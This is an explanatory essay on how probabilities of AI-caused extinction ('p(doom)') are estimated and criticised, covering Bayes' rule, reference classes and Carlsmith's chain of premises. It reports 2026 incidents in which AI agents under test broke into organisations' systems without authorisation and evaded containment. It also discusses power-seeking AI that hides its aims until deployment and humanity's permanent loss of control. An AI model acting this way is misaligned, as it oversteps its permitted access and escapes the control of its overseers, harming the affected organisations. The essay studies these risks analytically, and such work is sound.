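# Subjective Probability and Trend Forecasts of Technological Catastrophe: How They Are Made and Why They Are Distrusted

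## What it means to put a probability on a technological catastrophe

A forecast of technological catastrophe is an estimate of how likely it is that some technology will kill most or all people, or permanently destroy most of humanity's prospects (an "existential catastrophe", a wider category than extinction). Most current forecasts concern advanced AI. Researchers use "p(doom)" for a person's subjective probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term seems to date from a 2009 comment on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. It spread more widely in 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and became a subject of general news in September 2026.

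On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, or making AI systems do what their makers intend, gave a probability that AI would kill all humans. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote, in a post quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than the smartest humans. In a follow-up reported in International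 Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* (2026), he called the risk from current models "low" and said he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves.

Hubinger's sentence specifies whose estimate it is, the outcome, the deadline and a lower bound on the probability, and news outlets soon got several of these wrong. Scripps News, in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reported his estimate as under 10 per cent. The Irish Times, in *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), shortened the deadline from a decade to four years, and L'Express, in *La probabilité que l’IA détruise l’humanité*, attributed the estimate to Coxon.

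Other well-known people have published figures that range from almost zero to almost one. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) collected a dozen of them and warned that many experts give no timeframe and that people mean different things by "doom". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* has a similar list. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, gave two figures in BBC interviews. The Greek newspaper Eleftheros Typos covered the Radio 4 interview in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* ("Artificial intelligence"), and NDTV Profit covered the Newsnight interview in *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026).

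| Person | Figure | Date | Outcome | Deadline | Figure reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | under 0.01% | April 2024 | AI wipes out humanity | none given | Grey and Segerie |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | December 2024 | catastrophe for humanity | 30 years | Eleftheros Typos |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% "not unreasonable" | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | NDTV Profit |
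| Elon Musk, head of xAI | about 20% | undated | "doom", unspecified | none given | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | September 2025 | things go "really, really badly" | none given | Axios |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | undated | "doom", unspecified | 100 years | Axios |

The deadline attached to a forecast matters a good deal. If the danger were the same every year, 10 per cent in ten years would come to about 27 per cent in thirty. On that assumption Hinton was more worried in 2026 than in 2024, although his two figures look similar. (The thirty-year deadline comes from the newspaper's headline, not from his quoted words.) The definition of doom can matter as much. In April 2023 Paul Christiano, formerly head of alignment at OpenAI, put the chance that humanity will have irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about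 50 per cent, but the chance of extinction at only about 20 per cent. Some figures are also conditional. In October 2026 Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, gave 50 per cent on the assumption that somebody creates superintelligence. A person who accepted his figure but thought superintelligence only 20 per cent likely would put the chance of disaster from superintelligence at 10 per cent.

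Even one person can give two estimates of the same risk. In June 2024 Hinton said that his own impression was above 50 per cent, but that he lowered it to 10–20 per cent to allow for the views of others. He told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", Axios reports. Yet he also told the BBC that it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1 per cent, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* (2026). So he thinks that nobody knows how to make the estimate, but that some estimates are worse than others. Whether those beliefs are consistent depends on what a probability is.

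### Frequency and degree of belief

An insurer who gives a driver a 5 per cent chance of an accident this year has counted similar drivers and found that about five in every hundred had one. On the frequency view, a probability can only be a share of cases in a long run of similar cases. The mathematician Richard von Mises, who developed this view in the 1920s, accepted that it gives meaning to the death rate among forty-year-old men but not to the probability that one particular man of forty will die this year.

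Human extinction has no long run of cases, so a percentage attached to it only makes sense on the other view, that a probability measures how strongly a person believes something, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Philosophers call this a subjective probability or credence. One way to explain what a credence means is to compare it with drawing a ball from an urn. Hubinger's figure means that he is more confident that AI will kill everyone by 2036 than that a ball drawn blindly from an urn of ten red and ninety white balls will be red.

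Credences have to obey rules. Frank Ramsey, in the 1920s, and Bruno de Finetti, in the 1930s, explained the rules by way of bets. Suppose somebody gives 10 per cent to a catastrophe and 95 per cent to its absence, and will pay accordingly. A bookmaker can sell them one ticket for 10 pence and another for 95 pence, each of which pays a pound if it wins. Exactly one of them will win, and the buyer has lost 5 pence whatever happens. (With extinction nobody would be left to collect, which is a good reason to prefer the urn.)

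But these rules require only consistency. LeCun can give doom a probability of 0.01 per cent and its absence 99.99 per cent, Yampolskiy can give the reverse, and no bookmaker can devise a set of bets that guarantees either of them a loss. Choosing between their views takes evidence and some account of how evidence should change a belief.

### How evidence changes a belief, and how results grade it

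Bayes' rule is that account. It is simplest in terms of odds, which set the chance that a claim is true against the chance that it is false, so that 5 per cent becomes odds of 1 to 19. The rule then reads:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a traveller is waiting for her suitcase on a route where the airline loses one bag in twenty. That frequency is the base rate, and the flights over which she counts it are the reference class. She takes the base rate as her prior, the probability she holds before looking at the belt, which gives odds of 1 to 19 that her bag is lost. Nine-tenths of the bags then come out without hers. This was certain to happen if the airline lost her bag, and had a one in ten chance of happening if her bag is on its way. The likelihood ratio is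 therefore 10, her new odds are 10 to 19, and she should now put the probability that her bag is lost at about 34 per cent. If the airline lost only one bag in a thousand, she should put it at about 1 per cent after the same wait.

The same arithmetic explains why two people can learn the same news and remain as far apart as before. Suppose both agree that some incident, such as a group of AI agents breaking into a company's servers, is three times as probable (an invented figure) if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it is not. If one began with a 10 per cent probability of catastrophe and the other with 0.01 per cent, they move to 25 per cent and 0.03 per cent. Both have calculated correctly, and in practice they would probably disagree about the factor of three as well.

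A forecaster's results can show whether their credences deserve trust. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they give a 20 per cent chance happen about one time in five, so judging calibration takes many forecasts. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes two requirements around which the psychologist Philip Tetlock built his research on forecasting. The forecast must be tied to an objective measure, and it must have a deadline, so that people can wait and check the result. Harford notes that waiting does not work well for forecasts of the death of all humans. Survival would also be weak evidence. Ten years of it are only 1.11 times as probable on a credence of 0.01 per cent as on one of 10 per cent (0.9999 divided by 0.9), so by Bayes' rule they would barely count against Hubinger's forecast. Tetlock now takes part in a project that also forecasts smaller AI disasters,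 starting at a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses, because people can observe those.

A probability gives a reason to act only when combined with what is at stake. The usual way to combine them is to calculate an expected value, by multiplying the size of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers gives the example that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, one-thousandth of the world's population. This result depends on the assumed 0.1 per cent, and with a reduction a thousand times smaller it falls to about eight thousand. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* (2026) objects that once extinction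 enters the calculation, almost any sacrifice to prevent it looks tolerable, although we can infer little about an outcome's probability from its severity.

### Three claims that the debate confuses

Critics of p(doom) make at least three separate claims, although they often sound as if they agree with one another. A reply to one claim may not answer the others.

The most sweeping claim is that a unique event cannot have a probability at all. Xataka's *Están jugando con nuestras vidas* (2026) comes close to this, saying that Hubinger's 10 per cent means absolutely nothing and could just as well be 90 per cent or zero. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* (2026) makes the milder claim that people are assigning probabilities where they have no framework for doing so. No new data could settle this dispute, because it is about meaning. Von Mises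 would side with the critics. Anyone who thinks of probability as a degree of belief will answer that every event is unique if described closely enough, and that people still reason about the odds of next year's election or a particular patient's operation. If the critics are right that 10 per cent is meaningless here, then so is 0.01 per cent, and so, strictly, is the statement that extinction is unlikely.

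Other critics accept that such events can have probabilities but argue that these particular estimates are poorly supported. The software engineer Jake Gold takes this line in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026). He grants that numbers can help people compare and update uncertain beliefs. But he objects that the public hears "10%" from an alignment scientist and assumes it reflects expertise and evidence, when nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction and no field has a record of predicting one. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the case more systematically in Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), a repost of their 2024 essay. They argue that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by counting past cases, deducing the answer from a trusted model, or offering a personal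 judgement. Car insurers can count past cases, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact by combining counts with physics, because the system is purely physical. Narayanan and Kapoor find neither a suitable set of past cases nor a theory for extinction by AI, so forecasters can offer only personal judgement.

Better data, a tested model or a good forecasting record could in principle answer this claim, but not the one about meaning. Its supporters can also still prefer one number to another. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses, and she takes the wide spread among them as a sign that "we are clueless", but she has also written that the lower estimates are probably closer to the truth. Grey and Segerie accept most of this criticism, including the lack of any standard method. They write that no objective probability is available,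 but that the judgements of knowledgeable people are still an important input to decisions about priorities.

A separate objection is that even a well-founded probability should not by itself guide law. Narayanan and Kapoor make this objection too, though they mix it with their doubts about the numbers. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that in a liberal democracy this justification should not rest on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would burden particular companies and users in order to reduce a speculative risk. Taken alone, the principle would apply even to a forecaster with an excellent record who could not explain their figures. It applies only to the state, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such forecasts in academic work or private decisions.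 They acknowledge that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late.

Harford has a more practical reason for thinking that accuracy is not enough. He retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Even a perfectly accurate forecast might not have helped them, because they had not asked whether that power would be in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Similarly, we could know p(doom) exactly and still not know which safeguard to build first.

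Many people shape a figure like Hubinger's between the first assumption and a law. A forecaster picks a starting probability, often by deciding which past events resemble the one in question. They may then split the catastrophe into a chain of steps, give each step a probability and multiply. To put a date on the result, they extend a trend in AI progress, and the date depends heavily on the curve they choose. Surveyors collect answers from many such people and publish a middle value, while other researchers test forecasters on questions that resolve sooner, hoping to learn whose answers deserve weight. The public may then hear the number as a safety alarm, though Axios notes that inside a lab it can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Finally, somebody decides whether to act. An early change affects the final figure. If the starting odds were ten times lower and everything else stayed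 the same, a final figure of 10 per cent would become about 1 per cent.

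## How the starting probability is chosen

Bayes' rule multiplies a forecaster's starting odds, so people who update correctly can still arrive at almost any probability. Suppose three people agree that a piece of evidence is ten times more likely if AI is going to kill everyone than if it isn't. The table shows their probabilities after one such piece of evidence and after three independent pieces.

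| Prior | After one piece | After three pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 100,000 | about 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1% | about 50% |
| 1 in 10 | about 53% | about 99% |

The most sceptical of the three would need six pieces to reach even odds. When there is plenty of evidence and everyone reads it the same way, the starting point stops mattering. Astronomers may start with different hunches about where a comet is heading, but they will agree after a few weeks of observations. The evidence on extinction by AI is thin, and people read it differently. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, suspect that what people believed when they entered the field strongly influences their forecasts.

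The prior can also be wrong by an enormous factor. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, compares the problem with guessing the population of Tanzania. Even someone with no idea knows that it is more than ten thousand and no more than about a billion, which limits the error. The probability of extinction has no such lower bound, and both one in a thousand and one in a billion sound like "very unlikely".

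### Which past cases to count

The traveller waiting for her suitcase took her prior from flights on the same route. She could also have counted all the airline's flights, or only those in December, and each count might have given a different figure. Any case belongs to many classes, and nothing about the case settles which one to use. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that estimates of the probability of a car accident might vary by 20 per cent depending on the data chosen, which an insurer can tolerate. The choice is harder in politics. When Greece seemed about to leave the eurozone in 2015, a forecaster could have compared it to failed negotiations, states withdrawing from international agreements or forced changes of currency. Tetlock, who gives this example, thinks such comparisons are still useful. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that extinction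 by AI is far less like any past event than a Greek exit would have been.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, began with events that killed a large share of humanity. *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* combines lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters. Since 1500, eleven events have each killed at least 1 per cent of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2 per cent a year. Deadlier events were proportionally rarer, so the rate for events that kill a tenth of humanity is about 0.2 per cent a year, or 5 per cent over 25 years. All eleven events were wars, famines or epidemics. Many new technologies appeared in those centuries and none caused a catastrophe of this size, which Steinhardt takes as a reason to start with a low probability for any new one.

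He then looked for what the great killers had in common. They either began on a huge scale, as the largest natural disasters do, or had a way of reaching it, by copying themselves or by coordinating. AI systems can copy themselves, adapt quickly and perhaps coordinate, so Steinhardt added 10 percentage points for AI to the 5 per cent. History supplied the 5. The 10 is his own judgement, and it is twice as large. (His outcome is also the death of a tenth of humanity, which is a long way short of extinction.)

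The starting probability depends on the unit of time as well as the reference class. Steinhardt counts by the year, but he notes that the world economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as in the nineteen centuries before. If danger grows with the economy, the next 25 years will be far more dangerous than 25 years of the sixteenth century were. He sees no sign of this in his data so far, though he would like a more careful analysis.

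Extinction rates for other species give much lower or much higher figures. According to the fossil record, an average species has roughly a one in a million chance of dying out in any year, or 0.005 per cent over fifty years. But about 34 per cent of mammal species disappeared between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, when the background rate would have removed about 4 per cent. Following a review, Steinhardt attributes this mainly to humans, with climate change making it worse. People who fear AI often have this precedent in mind, because humans were a new and more capable species arriving among animals that had no defences against them. Steinhardt adds that most new predators do not wipe out their prey, but humans could, partly because they ate many things and so did not starve when one kind of prey ran out.

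The broadest comparison is *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023), which its author describes as a rough exercise. It collects figures for the share of other species that newly dominant species drove to extinction, which range from 0 to 67 per cent. Their weighted arithmetic mean is 6.7 per cent, while their weighted geometric mean, which is more sensitive to very small values, is 0.5 per cent. A reader who accepts the reference class and all the data can still change the prior about thirteenfold by choosing a different average.

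He also counted past inventions that might have seemed threatening before anyone built them. None of them killed everyone, so the raw count gives a prior of zero, which is useless because no evidence could shift it. Statisticians often therefore add half an imaginary extinction and half an imaginary survival to the count. Eighty harmless inventions then give a prior of about 0.6 per cent (0.5 divided by 81), and seven give about 6 per cent. Adding one whole imaginary case of each kind instead raises the prior for eighty inventions to 1.2 per cent. The prior thus depends largely on which inventions are listed as having once looked frightening and on the convention for adding imaginary cases. All such counts also have the problem that nobody would be around to make them if an earlier invention had killed everyone.

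In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander shows how easily an opponent can answer one reference class with another. If someone argues that the base rate is about 0 per cent because a hundred major inventions have not killed humanity, an opponent can reply that it is about 100 per cent because a more intelligent successor has replaced a species of early human about a dozen times. Alexander reports that LessWrong users call this "reference class tennis" and think it better not to play. The 100 per cent figure is a debating point, and the fossils do not clearly support it. Asked about the same class, Freitas Groff thought that modern humans might have caused the extinction of perhaps one of about eighteen related species, the Neanderthals, and that a changing climate was the better-supported explanation for most of the others.

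| Reference class | Starting figure | What the figure measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary extinction of species | 0.005% over 50 years | an average species dies out | Steinhardt |
| Other alleged threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | 0.005% on average, at most 0.06%, over 50 years | humans die out | Freitas Groff |
| Mass-death events | 5% over 25 years | a tenth of humanity dies | Steinhardt |
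| Threatening inventions | 0.6–6% | humans die out | Freitas Groff |
| Major inventions | 1–18% | society is transformed, as in the industrial revolution | Freitas Groff |
| Arrival of a more capable species | 0.5% or 6.7%, depending on the average | share of other species that die out | Freitas Groff |
| Successors to early humans | about 100% | the older species dies out | Astral Codex Ten |

Freitas Groff's different ways of combining his classes give priors for extinction by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. LeCun's figure of under 0.01 per cent is just below that range, and Hinton's 10 per cent is well inside it. Two people could therefore disagree as much as LeCun and Hinton do before either mentions any facts about AI. The same exercise suggests that AI is much more likely to take control of a large share of the world's resources, which counts as doom under some definitions,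 than to kill everyone. The averages for such a takeover are about 16 to 26 per cent.

### Why asteroids are easier

Narayanan and Kapoor reject all of these classes as a source of numbers. They think that nobody knows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and that we can't infer either from extinct animals or the industrial revolution. They accept that history can give qualitative lessons.

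Their contrasting case is an asteroid impact. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts. They can use these records to estimate how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, then extend that relationship to impacts larger than any on record. Researchers can then use data from nuclear weapons tests, with some assumptions from physics, to estimate how large an impact would throw up enough dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world.

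A long record is not enough without the theory, as an example from titotal shows. Researchers compiled records of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years and found that the death tolls followed a regular curve. When titotal extended this curve to the whole human population, it gave a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack would cause extinction within fifty years. He advises against taking this seriously. The death tolls in the data span a thousandfold range, and the estimate depends on the curve holding over a further ten-millionfold range. A slight downward bend would make the answer a thousand times smaller. The slope also changed considerably during the fifty years, as terrorists and their weapons changed, whereas asteroids still obey the same laws of motion. Even for asteroids, titotal points out, nobody can reliably estimate whether humanity would manage to deflect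 one.

Forecasters have no small losses of control over superintelligence to count, and a curve fitted to the few deaths from present AI systems would describe only those systems. Some researchers have tried to use a theory instead, for example by assuming that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider those assumptions far shakier than the astronomers' and observe that such a theory does not address whether people would lose control of the resulting AI.

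Narayanan and Kapoor reposted the essay because talk of p(doom) had become so prominent, and they judged that the newer estimates were no more rigorous than those of 2024. Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting platform Metaculus, had argued in an early reply, *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), that probabilities for rare and distant events can still be useful, including for policy. Nobody in this exchange has produced a reference class or a theory that a sceptic would have to accept, and on that point Narayanan and Kapoor seem to be right. Some starting figures can still be better supported than others, because one side can make a better case about whether AI is more like a new predator or a new kind of loom.

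### What the break-ins of 2026 are worth

In 2026, AI agents that leading developers were testing got into real organisations' computer systems without authorisation. If events can shift people's priors, these incidents should be good candidates.

A worried reader will ask how often such incidents would happen in a world where AI stays under control. The agents got around barriers in pursuit of a goal, and the developers failed to contain them despite having every reason to. Worried readers have for years described events like these as an early stage of catastrophe. They might say the incidents are five times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as they are if it stays under control (this figure and the next are invented).

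An unworried reader will point out that the developers were testing the agents' ability to hack, and that the agents hacked the wrong target. Accidents like this are likely in almost any future with capable agents, including the many that turn out fine. The developers also found out and tightened their safeguards, and a scare at this stage may prevent something worse. This reader might assign a ratio of 1.2, or even one below 1, which would slightly lower their probability of catastrophe.

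If the worried reader starts at 10 per cent and the unworried reader at 1 in 1,000, the incidents move them to about 36 per cent and 0.12 per cent. If each used the other's likelihood ratio for the incidents, the worried reader would move only to about 12 per cent, and the unworried reader to 0.5 per cent. They disagree about what the incidents mean, but most of the gap between them comes from their starting probabilities.

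Anyone who multiplies the odds by five again for each new report will soon be almost certain of extinction, but the incidents are not independent. They involve similar agents, training and tests, so the second break-in is weaker evidence than the first. The opposite mistake is to claim afterwards that one expected the break-in all along. A reader who would have called it very unlikely a year earlier, believing that developers had their agents under control, should not now give it a ratio near 1. The incidents are much better evidence for a narrower claim, that developers can fail to contain the agents they already have. The two readers could agree on a large ratio for that claim and still disagree about how often such failures lead to extinction.

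### Whether new knowledge rules out a probability

Some critics hold that no prior is legitimate here, however carefully the forecaster picks the cases. Vaden Masrani sets out their argument, which goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*. The growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history. Nobody can predict today what people will only discover tomorrow, since anyone who could would have discovered it already. So nobody can predict the course of history, at least where new knowledge shapes it. Popper did allow predictions of the form "if these conditions hold, this will follow".

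The physicist David Deutsch extends this to probabilities. According to *David Deutsch on how to think about the future*, he argues that we don't know the possible outcomes or the options people will have, so the concept of probability is invalid in such cases. In New York Moves, he imagines a prisoner who may yet escape by thinking of something new. The prisoner cannot know the idea today, so he should not plan as if it will never come. Likewise, a mathematician who calls a problem hard does not mean that nobody is likely to solve it. Ben Chugg, who has argued against longtermism on similar grounds, asks what the parameters of a statistical model of extinction would be. Chugg writes that he could state a number and call it his belief, but it would be unclear what it meant for that number to be accurate.

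Masrani uses Bayes' rule in his own machine learning research, but he objects to probabilities that are not based on counts or simulations. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord starts from the expert community's view that there is roughly a one in two chance of AI outperforming humans at almost every task within a century. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Masrani imagines another expert replying that the chance is 0.00001 per cent. Neither expert has given the other a reason to change their estimate. Masrani would prefer that people propose courses of action and criticise them until one survives, without weighing anything by probability.

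Masrani and Alexander disagree about what a president would do if a flying saucer were on its way to Earth. Alexander says that the president would put the army on alert but not the banana plantations, and that this implies a judgement about what the aliens are likely to do. Masrani says that the president would reject the idea of alerting the plantations because it "won't accomplish anything". But to know this, the president would seemingly have to think it improbable that the aliens want bananas.

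The argument from new knowledge also proves less than it seems to, because people can sometimes estimate how often discoveries come without knowing what they will be. A drug company cannot say which of its compounds will work, but it knows from earlier trials roughly what share succeed. A Popperian can reply that drug trials supply counts and extinction does not, but that is Narayanan and Kapoor's objection again, and it does not depend on a theory of knowledge. Deutsch's example of the prisoner whom a new idea might save is not reassuring either, because a new idea in a dangerous technology might also kill everybody. Masrani himself thinks the risk from AI deserves time and money, because the alternative of doing nothing has not stood up to criticism.

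### What total ignorance allows

The economist Tyler Cowen accepts such probabilities but thinks they should all be low. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), he writes that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or of fossil fuels, and that the right attitude to AI is "radical agnosticism", in which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely", including extinction. He suggests that the future looks worse to people the longer they argue about it, because it is easier to describe how everything might blow up than how a complicated society would hold together. If he is right, those who have thought longest about AI risk will tend to overestimate it. He supports work on alignment, and has funded some, but concludes that society should "take the plunge".

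Alexander's reply, in Astral Codex Ten, reduces this argument to two steps: nobody has any idea what will happen, therefore it will be fine. If astronomers spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, nobody could say what it would do, and few people would find that reassuring. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want and giving each a probability of 1 per cent wouldn't help, because there is no reason to treat them as equally likely. Some are broad, such as wanting to study us, and others are absurdly specific, such as following a religion that requires them to hand out gingerbread. Alexander's own figure for extinction by AI was 33 per cent at the time. A reader commenting on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* concluded that radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic.

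Cowen has more recently asked whether the pessimists believe their own numbers. If they do, he argues in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), they should bet against the stock market, for instance by buying puts, which are contracts that gain value when prices fall. If they think markets price distant risks badly, they have even more reason to buy. The newsletter Slow Boring answers that people worried about AI safety mostly give bullish advice, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, because they expect AI to advance very fast. A put pays only if prices fall while the market still exists. Somebody who expects a boom and then sudden extinction would keep their shares to the end, so their portfolio is little guide to how likely they think extinction is. Cowen's argument is stronger against people who predict a long, visible decline before the disaster.

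Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) defends probabilities for unique events at more length. He argues that a number is a clearer way of saying "unlikely", and that giving one does not imply any particular amount of knowledge. The chance of heads is 50 per cent for a fair coin, and also for a coin that you suspect is biased when you have no idea which way. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him about unique events in general.

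But he also says that someone with no knowledge at all of whether AI could destroy the world should put the probability at 50 per cent. This figure depends entirely on how one divides up the outcomes, so it is less neutral than it sounds. If the outcomes are "AI kills everyone" and "AI does not", treating them equally gives 50 per cent. But there could also be four outcomes: nobody builds superintelligence, it does as people tell it, it escapes control but leaves people alive, or it kills everyone. Treating these equally gives 25 per cent. The rule also produces contradictions when applied to several questions at once. A person equally ignorant about AI, engineered diseases and nuclear war might give each a 50 per cent chance of being the thing that finally kills off humanity. Those chances add up to 150 per cent, so the bookmaker of the previous section could offer that person a set of bets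 that guarantees they lose money.

The 50 per cent rule has the same flaw that Alexander found in the list of a hundred alien motives, but his case doesn't depend on that rule. He says that anyone who finds 50 per cent absurd is drawing on what they already know. They know that the world has lasted a very long time and that most technologies don't destroy it, which argues for a low prior. They also know that AI is more dangerous than a new nutcracker, so they can't simply count technologies and treat AI as a typical one. His own estimate of a 20 per cent chance that all humans die by 2100 plainly relies on some knowledge too.

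A milder version of the same mistake is common. titotal imagines asking a friend how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a giant eruption in the next fifty years. The friend knows nothing about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99 per cent confident of safety, so he says 5 per cent. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which makes his answer about 700 times too high. Someone who knows very little about an event can still have good reason to think it extremely unlikely. The opposite error is to take a tiny probability from a class of harmless inventions and treat it as the humble estimate for AI, when the question is whether AI belongs in that class.

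A forecaster can avoid choosing a single starting probability by giving a range. *‘We simply do not know’* distinguishes cases in which nobody can assign any probability to the known outcomes from cases of "bounded uncertainty", in which the probability lies somewhere within a band. In the second kind of case, a forecaster could give the prior as 0.01 to 17 per cent, roughly Freitas Groff's range. This is more honest than 50 per cent, but after evidence that is ten times likelier if the danger is real than if it is not, the band becomes 0.1 to 67 per cent. The forecaster also has to choose which reference classes set the ends of the band.

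## How multiplying a chain of steps produces a risk figure

Many forecasters try to do without a reference class and instead multiply the probabilities of the steps that would lead to a catastrophe. Nobody disputes the rule they use, which for three steps reads:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B)

Each step's probability must be its probability if the earlier steps have happened. Suppose a flight leaves late one day in five, and a passenger misses her connection on a quarter of those days and never on the others. The chance of a late flight and a missed connection is one-fifth times a quarter, or 5 per cent. Someone who multiplied one-fifth by the overall frequency of missed connections, also 5 per cent, would wrongly get 1 per cent.

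### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain about AI is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith considered AI systems that make and carry out plans, model how power would help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. He estimated the chance that people will build such systems and permanently lose control to them by 2070.

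| Premise | Probability if the earlier ones hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
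| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith expected a perfectly safe system to be very hard to build, because developers train AI by selecting for behaviour they can measure and don't directly choose the objectives it ends up with. But he gave the third premise only 40 per cent, because training hard against visible power-seeking might be quite effective, and a system that hid its aims until deployment would need a fairly particular set of motives. He doubted the fourth premise mainly because he expected smaller failures to give warning first. He doubted the fifth because a world that had suffered a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, might still recover.

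Carlsmith called these numbers unstable, and in May 2022 he added a note that his total had risen above 10 per cent. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five premises is enough to raise the total to 12 per cent, and subtracting ten lowers it to 1.8 per cent. His low and high values for the premises produced totals from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending partly on his mood.

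The total for any six-step chain is this sensitive to the probability given to each step. If every step has a probability of 90 per cent, the total is 53 per cent. At 70 per cent a step it is 12 per cent, and at 50 per cent it is 1.6 per cent. Most people would struggle to say whether they find something like the second premise 70 or 90 per cent likely.

Other people have put their own probabilities into Carlsmith's argument. Rohin Shah, who edited the Alignment Newsletter, got 3 per cent before looking at Carlsmith's figures, and about 4 per cent after deciding that his probability for the fourth premise had been too low. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction by AI, gave an 85 per cent chance that such systems would arrive, a 95 per cent chance that alignment would be hard if they did, and a 95 per cent chance of catastrophe after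 that, which comes to about 77 per cent. Soares's result was about fifteen times Carlsmith's, although they accepted much the same outline of events.

### Whether long chains understate the risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute, thinks forecasters should not use this method, and calls its characteristic mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. The main example in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of whether Donald Trump would win the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass and gave him at best a 50 per cent chance at each, so at most about 2 per cent overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75 per cent.

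Arbital's criticism is that Silver misjudged Trump's chances in the late stages if he had already got through the early ones. A candidate who has done that is probably stronger than expected. Correcting this error alone, by giving the last two stages a combined 75 per cent, would have raised Silver's total from 1.6 to 4.7 per cent. Arbital accepts that a low figure may still have been reasonable in August, and one surprising result can't prove that 2 per cent was wrong.

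Treating dependent steps as independent can, in an extreme case, make the result far too low. Suppose a jar holds sweets that are all the same colour, which is equally likely to be red, green or blue. The chance that the first six sweets are all blue is one in three, because the first settles the rest. Multiplying the draws as if they were independent gives one in 729. Similarly, the 40 per cent Carlsmith gives his fifth premise has to be the probability in a world that has built dangerous systems, failed to act on the warnings and already lost a trillion dollars. Someone who pictures today's institutions dealing with the problem will choose too low a number, a difficulty Carlsmith lists himself.

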